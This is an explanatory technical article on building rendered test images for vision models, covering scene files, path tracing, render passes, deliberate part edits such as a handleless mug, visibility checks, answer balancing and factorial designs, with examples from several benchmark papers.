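# Rendered Test Images for Vision Models: Controlled Edits, Lighting Changes and Deliberately Introduced Errors

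## What a rendered benchmark is and how its images are made

A rendered benchmark is a set of test images that a computer program calculates from descriptions of three-dimensional scenes, together with questions or labels whose correct answers follow from those descriptions. Researchers use these images to measure what vision models can recognise, locate or describe. Photographs serve the same purpose, but a photographer can rarely change one property of a scene without changing anything else. The builder of a rendered scene can do this by editing one value and running the program again.

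A benchmark builder can render a white mug on a table, then delete the mug's handle and render the scene again with the same table, lamp and camera. The builder then shows each image to a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, and asks whether the mug has a handle. A model that answers yes both times is probably relying on what mugs usually look like. A model that answers no both times may be unable to make out the handle at that angle and size, but a test with only the damaged mug would count its answer as correct. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) applies the same logic to edited photographs, including one of a handleless mug, and asks the model each question about both the original and the edit.

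### The scene file

The scene file is the description from which the image comes. For the mug it might look like this, in simplified form:

```
camera    0.8 m from the mug, 30° above the table, 45° field of view
lamp      square panel, upper left, white
table     mesh: table    material: matt wood
mug
   body     mesh: body     material: white glaze
   handle   mesh: handle   material: white glaze
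```

A mesh is a surface made of many small flat polygons, usually triangles, that defines an object's shape. The material determines how that surface reflects light. The indentation under "mug" shows the object hierarchy. The body and handle are separate parts with a common parent, so the builder can move the whole mug in one step or delete only the handle. If the modeller built the mug as a single mesh, someone has to separate the handle from the body before deleting it.

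Real scene files follow the same plan with more detail. In files for the research renderer Mitsuba, the camera entry also holds the image resolution and the number of light samples per pixel, and each shape has its own material, as its documentation page *Scene XML file format* describes. A builder can use a named parameter for a value such as the mug's colour and set it when starting the renderer, so one file can produce a variant for each value.

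*FORG3D* (Pang and Shi, 2025) is a toolkit that runs on the free 3D program Blender. It treats rendering as a function that maps a scene S to an image I and a record M of the parameters that produced the image. S consists of two objects, their relative position, rotations and distance, and the camera settings. M therefore contains the answer to a question such as "is the dog to the left of the bike?" without anyone having to inspect the image. The toolkit uses Blender's uniform default lighting, so studying shadows requires extending it or using other software.

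### From scene file to image

The renderer is the program that computes an image from the scene file. For each pixel, it has to find which surface is visible and how much light leaves that surface towards the camera. The rendering equation gives the amount of light. *Photorealistic Rendering and the Ray-Tracing Algorithm*, a chapter of the textbook Physically Based Rendering, describes the light leaving a point in some direction as the light the point emits plus the light it reflects. To get the reflected part, the renderer adds up the light arriving from every direction, weighting each contribution by how strongly the material scatters it towards the camera and by the cosine of the angle between the incoming light and the surface normal.

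The material's weighting varies greatly between objects. Physically Based Rendering's *Surface Reflection* gives lemon skin and mirrors as examples. Lemon skin absorbs most blue light and reflects most red and green, so it looks yellow from almost anywhere, apart from a whitish highlight at some angles. The reflection at a point on a mirror depends almost entirely on where the viewer stands.

A perfectly matt surface scatters light equally in all directions, and for a single small lamp the equation shrinks to one line:

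**B = C × I × cos θ**

- B is the brightness of the point in the image.
- C is the surface colour, meaning the fraction of arriving light that the surface reflects, from 0 to 1, with one value each for red, green and blue.
- I is the intensity of the light arriving at the point, measured as if the surface faced the lamp squarely.
- θ (theta) is the angle of incidence, between the direction to the lamp and the line perpendicular to the surface.

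A patch that faces the lamp has θ = 0 and cos θ = 1, so it gets full brightness. Tilting it by 60 degrees halves the brightness, and at 90 degrees the light only grazes the surface and B is zero. For a lamp that shines equally in all directions, I also falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the light. Physically based renderers also divide C by π so that the total light reflected in all directions is the fraction C of the light that arrives. According to Physically Based Rendering's *Diffuse Reflection*, the matt model fits paper and matt paint reasonably well but gets worse when light arrives at a shallow angle.

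The formula does not include the camera's position, so a matt patch keeps the same brightness when the camera moves. The highlight on a glazed mug, by contrast, moves across the surface.

To compute shadows, the renderer draws a line from the surface point to each lamp. If any object blocks the line, that lamp adds no light at that point. The renderer adds up the light from the lamps that aren't blocked. This is a large part of why it helps to edit the scene file instead of the picture. Once the handle is deleted from the file, it no longer blocks light, so its shadow disappears from the table without any retouching.

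The full equation is harder to solve because light also arrives from other surfaces, whose brightness depends on the same equation. Nobody can solve it exactly except in the simplest scenes, so a path tracer estimates it. It follows many random light paths per pixel as they bounce from surface to surface, and averages the light they carry. Too few paths leave the image grainy, and halving the grain takes about four times as many. *Spatial-Zero* (2026), a system that generates spatial puzzles for VLMs, uses Blender's built-in path tracer, Cycles, with 64 samples (paths) per pixel on images of 512 × 512 pixels, or nearly 17 million samples per image.

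Rasterisation is the older and faster method, and the usual one in games. The program projects each triangle onto the image, keeps the nearest one at every pixel and estimates the lighting with shortcuts. It can produce dozens of images a second, but with errors in shadows and reflections. EEVEE, Blender's fast renderer, works this way, and the *Limitations* page of the Blender manual lists the consequences. Light can leak through thin walls. Several effects use only the surfaces visible in the current image, so they fade out at its edges and ignore anything hidden behind another object.

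Suppose the mug stands in front of a mirror with its handle turned away from the camera. A reflection built only from surfaces visible to the camera would lack the handle. This is a serious fault in a benchmark about missing reflections, because an image labelled "correct" would contain the error being tested. Path tracing avoids this fault. Epic Games' *Path Tracer in Unreal Engine* recommends the engine's path tracing mode for ground-truth comparisons and describes materials in its reflections as free of the limits of the real-time modes. The gap between real-time rendering and path tracing has narrowed because Unreal Engine 5 includes Lumen, which Wright and Narkowicz describe in *Unreal Engine 5 goes all-in on dynamic global illumination with Lumen* as a fully dynamic system for bounced light and reflections. Either Lumen or path tracing will usually show the handle in the mirror.

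Path tracing takes time, and the total grows with the number of variants. In Unreal's path tracer, moving the camera or changing a material normally discards the samples collected so far and restarts the render. Interiors take longer than outdoor scenes because light bounces inside them for longer. Still, rendering time is modest at benchmark scale. For *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026) rendered 5,500 images with Mitsuba 3 in about ten hours on one data-centre graphics processor, or roughly six and a half seconds per image.

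### Render passes and exact labels

A render pass is an extra image of the rendered scene in which each pixel stores data instead of the final colour. Blender's *Passes* lists, among others, the distance to the nearest surface, the surface's position in space, the direction it faces and the number of the object it belongs to. The renderer needs most of this data anyway to colour the pixel, so saving it adds little work.

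A short script can use these passes to produce the labels that human annotators would otherwise draw by hand. The pixels that carry the handle's object number form its mask, and the smallest rectangle around the mask is the bounding box that an object detector should return. Since both mug images share a camera, the mask from the intact mug also marks where the other mug lacks a handle, more precisely than any annotator could outline an absent part. Esfahani and colleagues obtain shadow masks similarly, with a pass that marks every visible point where the chosen object blocks the lamp.

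Blender's object-number pass assigns each pixel to one object, although the colour image blends objects along their edges. The more elaborate Cryptomatte pass records several objects per pixel. Depth becomes noisy if the image has a blurred background. For glass, a setting determines whether the pass records the transparent surface or whatever lies behind it.

An exact label is exact only relative to a definition that somebody chose. When Pang and Shi showed volunteers 20 rendered images with automatic captions, the volunteers endorsed the captions more than 93% of the time on average in each of three categories. The disagreements all came from one bookshelf. The file recorded its orientation correctly, but people had trouble telling which side was the front. Esfahani and colleagues run into a related problem with objects that float above a table. Their mask covers the pixels that the edit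 changed, but it can miss the gap below the object that reveals the error.

### Factors, nuisance variables and corrupted states

A factor is a property of the scene that the builder varies on purpose, such as the camera angle or the direction of the light. A nuisance variable is a property that should not affect the right answer, so the builder either holds it fixed or randomises it. The same property can be either, depending on the question. The lamp's position is a nuisance variable if the question is whether the mug has a handle, but a factor if the builder wants to know whether the model still finds the handle in side light. Holding a nuisance variable fixed gives a cleaner comparison, but the result applies only to that value.

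A matched pair is two images of the same scene that differ only in one intended change, like the two mugs. Esfahani and colleagues build their benchmark from 500 base scenes, each with one physically correct image and ten that violate physics. The two images in a pair share a random seed and nuisance variables.

A corrupted state is a scene or object that the builder has deliberately made wrong and labelled as wrong. Examples include the handleless mug, a shadow that points towards the lamp, an object that hovers above the table and a mirror that does not show the object in front of it.

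Image corruption has a similar name but means degrading the picture, for example with blur or noise, while leaving the depicted scene unchanged. If a photograph of an intact mug is blurred, the right answer to "Does the mug have a handle?" is still yes, and the test measures whether the model can still give that answer. Deleting the handle leaves the picture sharp but changes the right answer to no. A model can do well on blurred images and badly on edited scenes, or the reverse, so a single "robustness" score that mixes them is hard to interpret.

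The wording of the question also matters. A mug whose handle has been removed without a trace looks like a tumbler, which is not defective. "Does it have a handle?" still has one right answer, but the answer to "Is anything wrong with this object?" depends on whether the model has reason to think the object is a mug.

### From CLEVR to vision-language models

Two projects from 2016 established much of how rendered benchmarks are made. One of them, *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016), tested whether systems that answer questions about images reason or exploit regularities in the data. The paper gives the example that people tend to ask "What covers the ground?" when the ground is covered in snow, so a system can answer "snow" without looking at the image. Johnson and colleagues rendered 100,000 images in Blender, each with three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes,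 two materials and eight colours. They randomly jittered the lights and camera as nuisance variables.

The images came with about a million questions, each also represented as a small program. For "How many red things are there?", the program selects the red objects in the scene data and counts them to get the answer. One object counts as "behind" another if it lies further along the camera's viewing direction, measured on the ground.

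A network given the CLEVR questions without the images scored close to what guessing gives on questions about size (50%, with two options), colour (12.5%, with eight), material (50%, with two) and shape (33.3%, with three). Any score above these levels therefore had to come from the image. Johnson and colleagues also cautioned that a hand-written program with built-in knowledge of the CLEVR world might do well and be useless anywhere else.

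Qiu and Yuille (2016), in *UnrealCV*, instead used an existing game engine. Their plugin for Unreal Engine 4 lets an outside program send text commands that move the camera, change a light, or fetch the image with its depth and object masks. As a demonstration, they tested Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector trained on photographs, on one sofa in one virtual living room. The camera always pointed at the sofa, and they varied the direction and height it viewed from. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a detector for finding the object and for ranking true finds above false ones.

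| Camera direction (azimuth) | Elevation 0° | Elevation 30° | Elevation 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | not visible | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 135° | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 180° | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| 225° | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 270° | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

People could easily spot the sofa from all these viewpoints. The detector's score ranged from 0.1 to 1.0, and both extremes occurred at an azimuth of 135 degrees, with the camera 30 degrees higher for the lower score. Averaged over the five directions, precision was 0.84 at an elevation of 30 degrees and 0.29 at 60 degrees. Qiu and Yuille suggested that the training photographs favoured certain views, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The test used one sofa, one room and one detector, so it shows that viewpoint can matter a great deal but gives little indication of how often it does. The unsolved problems Qiu and Yuille listed included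 transfer from synthetic to real images and meshes with no internal structure. The mesh problem has since eased. *LychSim* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a successor built on Unreal Engine 5, can label individual parts of an object.

The models being tested have changed more than the method. In 2016 they were detectors like this one, image classifiers, and small networks trained for a single question-answering dataset. Now they are mostly VLMs. A script can compare a detector's boxes with a mask, but a VLM returns text, so the builder has to word the question, fix the form of the answer and decide what counts as correct. Esfahani and colleagues ask each VLM to judge whether the image is physically consistent, identify the rule it breaks, draw a box around the affected region and give an explanation in words.

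VLMs and other language models have also begun to do some of the scene building. In *Spatial-Zero*, one component proposes a scene, another writes the Blender program for it, and a fixed geometric procedure computes the answer. The component that has to solve the puzzle receives four rendered views and the question, but not the scene data.

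## How the variants are built and checked

Every rendered benchmark starts from a stock of 3D models and ends as a set of images with questions and answers. In between, the builder goes through roughly these steps:

1. choose 3D objects and give them a common scale and orientation
2. arrange them in a scene
3. set the factors and make the edits
4. check every variant, and discard those that don't show the edit
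5. render the images
6. write the questions and answers from the scene data, and balance the answers
7. split the images by scene family

A mistake early in this list causes mistakes later in it. If one mug in the library faces the wrong way, every label that depends on its orientation will be wrong across hundreds of images, and none of those images will look odd.

### Choosing and aligning the objects

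Objaverse is a common source of 3D models. Deitke, Schwenk and colleagues (2022) built it from 818,000 objects that about 160,000 artists had uploaded to Sketchfab, an online marketplace, under licences that allow redistribution. The artists supplied names, tags and descriptions, but Sketchfab's 18 categories are too broad for finding specific objects such as mugs, so the researchers sorted 47,000 of the objects into 1,156 finer categories. They used an image classifier and the artists' text to choose 500 candidates per category, which crowdworkers then checked. The collection still reflects what artists enjoy making, so swords are far more common in it than in the real world, and it mixes realistic scans with cartoonish models.

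Part edits need an object that comes in separate parts. Many Objaverse models do, because the artist built them that way, but the pieces rarely match the parts a person would name. *EditHero* (Yu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for programs that edit 3D models, uses a library of objects already divided into parts and groups those parts into "slots", such as a head, an arm or a porch canopy. Software proposes slots based on the parts' captions and which parts touch. A reviewer then looks at renders with each slot highlighted and accepts, merges or renames it. A slot must be large enough to see in a render.

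3D models from different artists use different units, origins and facing directions. Ma and colleagues therefore annotate each object in LychSim, their platform on Unreal Engine 5, with a category, a standard scale, a standard forward direction, a caption and a reference point at the bottom centre. A script that puts a mug "at table height" may sink it halfway into the table if the mug has no such reference point. Without a standard forward direction, "camera at 30 degrees" shows the front of one chair and the side of another, so an average over chairs mixes the two views.

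### Laying out the scene

The builder can place a table, a mug and a lamp by hand for a test on one object. Crowded rooms need procedural generation, in which code places objects according to rules. Infinigen, a scene generator that runs in Blender, uses an optimiser that moves furniture until the rules are met.

In *InfiniBench* (Wang, Xue and Gao, 2025), the user describes a room in ordinary words, and a language model turns the description into constraints for such an optimiser, for example that there are three monitors and that the keyboard is on the desk. If the optimiser cannot satisfy the constraints, it returns a top-down map of the collisions and a list of unmet constraints, and the language model revises its constraints. In one example, only one of three monitors fits on the desk, so the model changes the constraints to specify a larger desk.

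InfiniBench also changes how the optimiser moves furniture, so that a table and its chairs can move as one cluster. Infinigen fixes the large furniture first, which can leave no space for the chairs around a table. In rooms with many objects, InfiniBench scored 0.98 out of 1 for fidelity to the description and Infinigen scored 0.64. LayoutGPT, in which a language model chooses the layout directly, scored 0.93 but averaged 13.5 collisions, against none for InfiniBench. This is a good reason to have the language model write the rules and a solver choose the coordinates.

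Ma and colleagues instead start from complete scenes that artists made for games, and mark where people can walk, where the roads are and which paths vehicles and pedestrians follow. Their software adds objects within those areas. It can also deliberately stretch the placement rules to produce unusually dense or cluttered scenes.

Whichever method produces the layout should run only once per scene family. If the optimiser runs again after each edit, it may also move the lamp or the table, and then the two images no longer form a matched pair. *Spatial-Zero* similarly leaves the layout unchanged between its program's check of the scene's geometry and rendering.

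### Moving the camera, swapping a material, adding an occluder

A builder who varies the viewpoint usually places the camera on an imaginary sphere around the object. Three numbers fix its position: the azimuth *a* (the angle around the object), the elevation *e* (the angle above the horizontal) and the distance *d*. Measured from the object's centre, the camera is at

**x = d × cos e × cos a,  y = d × cos e × sin a,  z = d × sin e**

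and points at the centre. With d = 0.8 m and e = 30°, the camera is 0.40 m above the centre of the mug and 0.69 m away horizontally. At 60° the two figures change places. Moving the camera closer enlarges the mug and also exaggerates its perspective. Narrowing the field of view only enlarges it, so a study of object size should change the field of view and leave the distance alone.

When an object changes, Yu and colleagues fit one set of cameras to all its states together. If they re-centred the camera on each state, a part that had moved could look as if it had stayed in place.

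To swap a material, the builder changes one entry in the scene file and renders again. A shortcut avoids the second render. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Seeing vs. Knowing*, who make training images for a photo editor, save three render passes: the surface colour A, the matt lighting L, and everything else Q, such as highlights. The image is then approximately

**L × A + Q**

To repaint a surface, Zhang and Zhang compute the expression with both the original colour and a new colour A′, then add the difference to the original image. Where the colour hasn't changed, the difference is zero, so those pixels stay identical, whereas a second render would add new noise. The method holds the lighting fixed, so a handle repainted red would cast no reddish light on the table. For this kind of repainting, they use it only in scenes without reflections.

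An occluder is an object that the builder places between the camera and the target. The builder varies how much of the target it hides, and can measure this by comparing the number of pixels the target covers in the scene with the number it would cover alone. If the occluder also casts a shadow on the target, the image tests occlusion and shadow at once, so the builder has to move the lamp or the occluder.

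### Editing one part

Edits to a part work the same way, on the lines of the scene file below the object's name. For the mug, an intact state and five errors might look like this:

```
intact      mesh: handle   moved: 0          turned: 0°    scale: 1.0
removed     (line deleted)
displaced   mesh: handle   moved: 5 mm out   turned: 0°    scale: 1.0
rotated     mesh: handle   moved: 0          turned: 90°   scale: 1.0
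rescaled    mesh: handle   moved: 0          turned: 0°    scale: 1.5
swapped     mesh: spout    moved: 0          turned: 0°    scale: 1.0
```

All these values are relative to a pivot, here the middle of the area where the handle meets the body. The choice of pivot affects the result of the edit. Turning the handle by 90 degrees about an axis that points straight out of the mug leaves it lying flat, which is an error. Because the body is round, turning the handle by the same angle about the mug's vertical axis produces an intact mug seen from another side. The pivot also matters for scaling, since a handle enlarged about its own centre sinks into the body.

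Removing a part is the simplest edit, but it can expose a hole, for example if the modeller left the body open underneath a handle. It can also leave other parts without support. When Yu and colleagues replace a part that supports others, they first remove the attached parts and put them back afterwards, all in separate steps.

For objects with joints, the builder can change an angle instead of a position. *Part-Level 3D Gaussian Vehicle Generation with Joint and Hinge Axis Estimation* (2026) puts seven car models with movable doors and wheels from the driving simulator CARLA into eight states each, which gives 56 cars. A half-open door is normal for a car, so these edits vary a factor without introducing an error. To get an error, the builder has to push the joint past its limit, for example until the door cuts into the bodywork.

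Each variant should have only one kind of edit. *Feedforward 3D Editing Learns from Semantic-Part Transformation* (2026) uses a language model to propose edits from an object's parts list, and instructs it to use one type per edit, keeping changes of shape separate from changes of material or colour. If a handle is made both larger and red, the builder can't tell which change a vision model noticed.

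### Checking an edited part

Swapping is the hardest edit because the new part comes from another object, with its own size and orientation. The program of Yu and colleagues searches the library for parts whose captions resemble the requested one. It finds the face where the part should attach, scales the part to fit, to between 0.75 and 2 times its original size, and snaps it into contact. It then runs four checks:

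- It can identify the face or point where the two parts meet.
- The gap between them is below 0.01 of the object's diagonal.
- The object is still one connected piece, allowing for a gap of that size.
- The fraction of interpenetration, where one part sits inside another, is below 0.02.

If a candidate fails, the program tries the next one.

A mug with a body 8 cm across and 10 cm tall, and a handle that sticks out 2.5 cm, has a diagonal of about 16.6 cm, so the largest permitted gap is 1.7 mm. With the camera 0.8 m away, a 45-degree field of view and an image 500 pixels wide, that is little more than one pixel. The displaced handle in the list above has a gap of 5 mm, about three times the limit, so it correctly fails the check. But the gap covers only about four pixels, and a model may miss it because the image resolution is too low. Narrowing the field of view to 20 degrees makes the gap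 about nine pixels wide.

In a benchmark with deliberate errors, sound variants must therefore pass all four checks, while a variant with a displaced part must fail the gap and connectedness checks but pass the interpenetration check. The rescaled handle can pass all four and still be wrong, because the checks test contact between parts, not whether the object makes sense.

Yu and colleagues' reviewers found many such cases after the automatic checks. They flagged parts of the wrong kind, such as a foot in place of a hand, parts with the wrong orientation or an implausible size, and attachments that had moved unnoticed when the part under them changed. Some written instructions were ambiguous or revealed where the part came from. The reviewers corrected what they could and cut the rest. The final benchmark has 2,755 edits on 252 objects, and a person has looked at each edit from several angles.

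Corrections took little work because the program logs every edit in a text file, with the slot, the library part, its exact pose and any new texture. To correct an edit, the reviewer changes its entry, and the program rebuilds that state and all later ones.

### Two lessons from GroundBench

*GroundBench* (Sattigeri, 2026) tests VLMs on which part of an object a robot should act on and how, for example by pushing or pulling it. The main set has 19 rendered objects, including a printer and a dishwasher. The benchmark needed a box around the target part in every image, but the rendering script had not saved the camera pose it computed for each object, so the part's 3D box could not be projected into the image. Sattigeri used approximate boxes, each centred on a point checked earlier.

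Recovering the poses later solved only part of the problem. For most of the push-buttons and one drawer, the library stored the part's 3D box in a different coordinate system from the mesh, so the projected box landed nowhere near the part. The obvious correction didn't work. Seven of the 19 boxes are now exact, and the other 12 are approximate and labelled as such. Sattigeri found the fault by drawing the box on the image and looking at it. In a later batch of 150 projected boxes, 24 failed the same check and were thrown out. Looking at 150 images takes very little time, and any builder who relies on automatic labels should do it.

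Sattigeri also considered swapping parts in the mesh, but put this off as too expensive. Instead, the benchmark keeps the same image and changes the question, so the model has to say what to do with a different part of the object. This produced 247 extra questions with almost no extra work, but in only 19 of them did the new part call for a different action from the old one. A single keyboard supplied 59 questions, and the answer to a question about a key is always "push". To get a useful set, Sattigeri had to search hundreds more objects for ones with two different actions, and ended up with 74 questions on 32 objects. Changing the question only works for parts that the object already has, so it can't be used to show a model a mug without a handle.

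After the trouble with the camera, the benchmark now records the exact render call, software versions and file checksum for each image in that later set. Ma and colleagues provide a single command in LychSim that returns enough data to rebuild the whole scene. Some of LychSim's placement settings move an object to a free spot when the requested one is taken, so labels should come from the recorded scene data, not the original plan.

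### How much software can take over

LychSim automates much of the routine work. With a few lines of Python, a builder can add an object, move it, and fetch the image with its depth, masks and surface positions. The same commands work for all three of Unreal's object formats. The platform computes an occlusion ratio, the share of an object that other things hide, and a truncation ratio, the share that lies outside the picture. With the part masks, these ratios let a builder check how much of each part, such as a mug's handle, is visible. A program can also use the Python interface to search automatically for scenes on which a model fails.

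Language models can operate LychSim too, through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for them to call outside software. Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 furnish rooms from a written brief. They instructed the agent (a model that acts in several steps) not to rely on its first guess about which way a chair faces, to look at the room from above and from the side, and to fix any errors it finds. The agent noticed and corrected a vase in mid-air, but it still produced some implausible layouts and colliding objects.

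Newer models do better, but their work still needs checking. *BlenderWorld* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 223 Blender scene tasks, with an AI judge marking the results against 2,651 yes-or-no criteria and for visual quality. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, scored 79.9 out of 100 and met every criterion on 42.2% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 came second with 73.0 and 25.6%, and no other agent met every criterion on more than 15.7%. The tasks were demanding, and some included animation and human figures, so an agent should fail less often at something simple like putting a mug on a table. Even GPT-6 Astra did better on manufactured products than on characters and animals.

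The kinds of failure matter more to a benchmark builder than the scores. In one of GPT-6 Astra's scenes, two people inspecting a soybean field vanish when the camera moves to the side. In a scene by GPT-5.6 Sol, a person who should be lying on the grass floats above it. The first scene would pass inspection from the original camera but spoil a sweep over azimuths. The second has the kind of error a benchmark might introduce on purpose, but it is labeled as sound. Inspecting images more often didn't reliably help. One agent inspected its images about 34 times per task, more than any other, and scored 51.3, while GPT-6 Astra did so 15 times.

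Yu and colleagues tested six language-model agents on single-part edits. All six left the rest of the object almost unchanged. They scored 0.88 to 0.99 out of 1 on removals, but only 0.10 to 0.49 on additions and 0.17 to 0.52 on replacements, which required building the new part in code. Edits took 1.5 to 6 minutes each. A sensible approach would be for an agent to delete and move parts, take replacements from a library and leave the fitting to a fixed program.

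### One mug, 1,728 images

Suppose the builder wants to test the mug in its six states from many viewpoints. The plan has 12 azimuths (every 30 degrees), elevations of 0, 30 and 60 degrees, 4 lamp positions and 2 backgrounds:

**12 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 6 = 1,728 images**

Esfahani and colleagues needed 6.5 seconds per image, and at that rate the whole set would take a little over three hours. Their images were 500 pixels square and showed simple shapes, so a detailed kitchen scene would take longer.

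Some of these images are useless because the mug's body hides the handle. Let azimuth 0° be the direction in which the handle points at the camera. For the mug described above, with the handle attached between 2.5 and 7.5 cm from the bottom and the camera 0.8 m away, the geometry gives this result for the intact state:

| Elevation | Azimuth 0° to 120° and 240° to 330° | Azimuth 150°, 180° and 210° |
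|---|---|---|
| 0° | handle visible | handle hidden |
| 30° | handle visible | handle hidden |
| 60° | handle visible | only the top visible, over the rim |

In the six camera positions where the handle is hidden, the intact mug and the mug without a handle look the same apart from shadows. A model that answers "no handle" for both gets one right and one wrong, whatever its abilities. Each position accounts for 4 × 2 × 6 = 48 images, so the builder has to discard 288, which leaves 1,440. Whether to keep the three positions at 60 degrees is a matter of judgement. If at least half the handle must show, the builder would discard those too, leaving 1,296 images.

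The camera positions from which the handle is hidden differ between states. The rotated handle lies flat and is 5 cm wide, so it sticks out on one side at azimuths of 150° and 210°. Keeping those images would give the rotated state more viewpoints than the other states, so their scores would not be comparable. It is simpler to drop a camera position for all six states if the intact handle is hidden there.

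The builder can find such positions before rendering. Yu and colleagues pick points on the surface of the edited part and draw a line from each to the camera to measure how much of the part is unobstructed. They do this for many directions and choose the one where the least visible edit in the sequence is easiest to see. Their estimate agrees closely with the number of pixels that change in the finished renders (a rank correlation of 0.95). Wang and colleagues score candidate viewpoints on whether the camera is in a valid place, the whole object is in the picture and the view is unblocked.

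Another approach is to render both states and compare the images. Zhang and Zhang use this comparison to make sure that added geometry stays hidden. They attach it to the far side of an object and keep it only if the original view hardly changes. For the mug, comparing images is less reliable than checking the handle itself. A lamp to one side can cast a hidden handle's shadow onto a visible part of the table, so the images differ although neither shows the place where the handle belongs. Such images would suit a question about shadows but not one about handles.

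At azimuth 0° and elevation 0°, the handle is visible but hard to see, because it is a white vertical bar in front of a white mug. The builder should keep images like this, since the answer is still visible, but record how many pixels the handle covers and how much it contrasts with the body. Otherwise a poor score at that angle looks like a weakness in recognising mugs.

### Questions, answers and splits

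The correct answers, which come from the scene data, are not evenly split between yes and no. Something is wrong with the mug in five of the six states, so a program that always answers yes to "Is anything wrong with this mug?" scores 83%. It would score 91% with ten faulty images for every sound one, the ratio in Esfahani and colleagues' benchmark. The answer to "Does the mug have a handle?" is yes in four of the six states, since the mug with a spout has none, so always answering yes scores 67%. Builders usually correct for this with balanced accuracy, which averages the score on images where the correct answer is yes and the score on images where it is no, so any constant answer gets 50%.

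Questions about position have a similar weakness if the camera always points at the mug, because the mug is then in the middle of every picture. Sattigeri reports that an earlier evaluation counted a model's chosen point as correct if it lay within 0.15 of the image diagonal from the target. Choosing the same point for every image scored 0.929. Sattigeri now bases the permitted distance on how widely the targets are spread. Randomly shifting the camera's aim in each image would also help.

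The wording can also give the answer away. Sattigeri tested three OpenAI models on 19 objects. When told where the target part was but not its name, they chose the right action for 26%, 26% and 53% of the objects. Always giving the most common action would have scored 53%. When given the part's name instead, they scored 74%, 68% and 68%. But in this set, parts with the same name always called for the same action, so the name was enough to determine the answer. GPT-5 got 13 of the 19 right with the name and the image, and 17 with the name alone. GPT-4o mini did depend on the image in one condition, where its score fell from 16 to 9 without it. The sample is small and each question ran only once, but testing without the image takes very little effort. A builder should do this for every question, as Johnson and colleagues did for CLEVR, and investigate any score well above chance.

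If part of the data is used for training, all images from one scene family have to stay on the same side of the train/test split. If the 1,440 mug images were split at random, nearly every test image would have a matching training image of the same mug in the same state, seen at an angle 30 degrees away, and a model could score well by memorizing the mug. Families that share an object, such as the same mug in two different kitchens, also have to stay on the same side.

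The images in a family also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Yu and colleagues built 457 edit sequences on 252 objects, and they resample whole objects to estimate the uncertainty of their scores, because sequences on the same object are not independent. By that standard, the 1,440 images count as a sample of one mug. Each further mug takes about 2.6 hours to render, so forty would take one graphics processor more than four days.

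## Varying one factor at a time, or all of them together

The 1,728 images planned for the mug combine every azimuth with every elevation, lamp position, background and state, which statisticians call a factorial design. The builder could also pick one reference image, say the intact mug at azimuth 30° and elevation 30°, and change one factor at a time, keeping the others at their reference values. This would take 23 images, made up of the reference image plus 11 more azimuths, 2 elevations, 3 lamp positions, 1 background and 5 states.

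A sweep is easy to interpret because only one factor changes. If accuracy drops as the azimuth varies, the change in azimuth caused the drop. But a sweep doesn't show what happens when two factors change at once.

### Two harmless changes that do damage together

Suppose a model has to name the object in pictures of many different mugs, from two viewpoints and on two tables. The accuracies here are made up:

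| | Bare table | Cluttered table |
|---|---|---|
| Seen from the side | 90% | 88% |
| Seen from above | 87% | 45% |

A sweep that starts from the side view on the bare table covers three of these cells. It finds that clutter costs 2 points and the view from above costs 3, so both look harmless, and the obvious guess for the two together is 85%. The real figure is 45%. The gap between them is the interaction:

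**interaction = both changed − only viewpoint changed − only table changed + neither changed**

The interaction here is 45 − 87 − 88 + 90 = −40 points. This could be because a mug seen from above is little more than a circle, which is enough to recognize it on a bare table but not among plates and jar lids.

The sweep's result also depends on the reference image. If the builder had started from the side view on the cluttered table, the same change of viewpoint would have lowered the score by 43 points.

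Rendering all four cells doesn't help if the builder publishes only an average for each factor. Across the two tables, the model averages 89% from the side and 66% from above, a loss of 23 points. But the loss is 3 points on one table and 43 on the other.

Because accuracy can't fall below zero, the interaction between two changes is harder to interpret for weak models. If a model scores 40% on the reference image and each change alone lowers accuracy by 30 points, adding the losses predicts −20% for both changes together. The measured score will be zero or a little more, so the interaction comes out positive, as if the two changes partly cancelled each other. Publishing all four accuracies (reference, each change alone, and both together) is safer than publishing the interaction alone.

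### What the full grid costs

In *PUG*, Bordes and colleagues (2023) used Unreal Engine to build a dataset of each kind. PUG: Animals shows 70 animal models in every combination of 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera orientations, for a total of 215,040 images. PUG: ImageNet has 724 objects from 151 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the photograph collection on which most image classifiers train. They changed one factor at a time for each object, producing 88,328 images, or 122 per object.

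PUG: ImageNet uses 64 backgrounds, 7 sizes, 9 textures, 18 camera orientations, 18 object orientations and 7 light intensities. Rendering every combination would produce more than 9 million images per object. At about one second per image, one graphics processor would need about 106 days for each of the 724 objects.

The builder can detect interactions with fewer images by drawing a random value of every factor for each image, then comparing the images that share a value or a pair of values. A few thousand images can cover most pairs of values several times, although hardly any full combination appears twice.

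### Early results: backgrounds, textures and a mug of coffee

Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built *3DB*, a Blender-based toolkit that can search a grid or sample at random. They used it to test ResNet-18, a small classifier that correctly labels 69.8% of ImageNet's validation photographs, with 3D models from 16 ImageNet classes.

They first rendered each object in an easy pose on a white background. ResNet-18 recognised the baseball and the lemon every time, but the mug in only 13.4% of renders, compared with 42% of ImageNet's mug photographs. Their mug results therefore concern an object that the classifier rarely recognised even in an easy pose.

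They then placed all 16 objects in 20 environments, in random poses and sizes. Average accuracy was five times higher in a factory yard than on a grey pier, and the background mattered much more for the orange and the lemon than for the tennis ball. They also put the mug in all 408 of their environments. Accuracy was highest against skies, fields and mountains, and lowest indoors and in cities, the opposite of what one would expect if the classifier relied on seeing mugs in their usual surroundings. Clutter is a more likely explanation, because backgrounds with more edges gave lower accuracy. But the environments also lit the scene, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the background from the effect of the lighting.

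Because they varied several factors together, they also found an interaction like the one in the made-up table. ResNet-18 was generally very accurate on the orange at a zoom factor of 2, but it failed at that zoom in one well-lit mountain scene.

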